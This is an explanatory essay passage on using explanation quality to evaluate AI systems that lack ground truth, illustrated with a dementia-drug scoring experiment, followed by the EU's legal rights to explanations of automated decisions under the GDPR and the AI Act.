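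These ratings don't measure moral correctness under any of the three standards. If there are moral facts, the raters may be wrong about them. If the right answer is the one people would accept on reflection, the raters would have to see what each piece of advice implies for other cases and have a chance to revise their views. And a survey isn't a fair procedure for settling a dispute when the people in the dispute never agreed to be bound by it. The ratings do show that readers are likely to find such advice persuasive, which is a reason to care about its quality.

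### Scoring the explanation instead of the answer

*Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to evaluate AI systems when ground truth is missing. The system explains each output, and people or other models score the explanations on qualities such as soundness, coherence, clarity and persuasiveness. The paper defines the system's performance as the combined quality of its explanations, and compares this to the way reviewers assess legal, medical and scientific work by looking at the evidence and reasoning. The method would also let developers keep testing a system after release without paying experts to label new answers.

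To show that the scoring is feasible, they used a clinical trial comparing an experimental drug, INM-176, with a standard treatment for Alzheimer-type dementia. They asked language models to explain why INM-176 was more effective. They requested some explanations that were sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive, and others that were clear and persuasive but unsound and incoherent. Different models then scored the explanations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), once from their default perspective and once in the role of a lay reader. The table gives the scores for the persuasive but unsound explanation.

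| Scorer | Soundness | Coherence | Clarity | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT, as lay reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude, default | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude, as lay reader | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both models identified the bad reasoning from their default perspective. When Claude played a lay reader, it raised its soundness score from 1 to 3, citing a lack of medical knowledge. The system's measured performance therefore depended on who was reading.

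A more basic problem is that every explanation argued for the same claim, that INM-176 was more effective, and the test did not check whether this was true. If it was false, the model that produced the better explanation would still have earned 4 out of 5 for soundness. Groth and colleagues define soundness by whether an argument's premises are "true, or plausible". A scorer needs ground truth to check that the premises are true, and checking only that they are plausible can let a wrong conclusion through.

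A wrong decision can have a good explanation, even when every premise is true. A model might predict that a patient will die within a year because she is 85, has advanced cancer and has been in hospital three times since spring. This explanation is clear, relevant and accurate, but she may still be alive five years later. A right decision can also have a poor explanation, as often happens when a grandmaster chooses a good move by instinct. Before using explanation scores in place of accuracy, developers would have to show, on questions with known answers, that decisions with higher scores are more often correct. The evidence from Parfenova's chess puzzles isn't encouraging, since a move was hardly more likely to be correct when its explanation mentioned the expected motif.

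The proposal suits the organ queue better than the drug trial. If the right decision is the one people would accept on reflection, examining the reasons for choosing Ana is a large part of examining the decision. But the scores would have to come from people who had considered the alternatives, and persuasiveness shouldn't count in the system's favour.

### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the firm gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But according to the Austrian court, the firm had rated her as not creditworthy in the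 assessment that led to the refusal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles CK to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm must explain this concisely and in plain language, so a formula or a list of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see.

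The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, whereas Babic and colleagues would ask the firm for a good reason to refuse CK. The Court's suggestion also avoids the weakness of LIME, because a firm can change CK's data, run its real model again and report what happens, without building a substitute model or understanding every calculation. Courts have long wanted this kind of explanation from people. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reviews American law and concludes that legal explanations usually have to show whether and how particular factors affected a decision. They may have to show, for example, whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently.

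The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *EU AI Act Article 86*, that person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company that built the system doesn't have to answer such requests.

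It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But Parliament and the Council amended Article 113 in July 2026, postponing the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but a company could argue that it covers no system until December 2027. CK's right under the GDPR doesn't depend on either date.

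Neither right requires the decision to be correct. Suppose the credit firm rejects anyone who has moved house three times in two years. It could meet the Court's requirements by telling CK this and adding that she would have passed with two moves, even if moving house barely predicts whether people pay their phone bills. The GDPR lets her correct a wrong address. Where the law permits a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or she has consented, the GDPR also lets her contest the result and have a person review it. She would know from the explanation which rule to challenge, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether it was a good rule.
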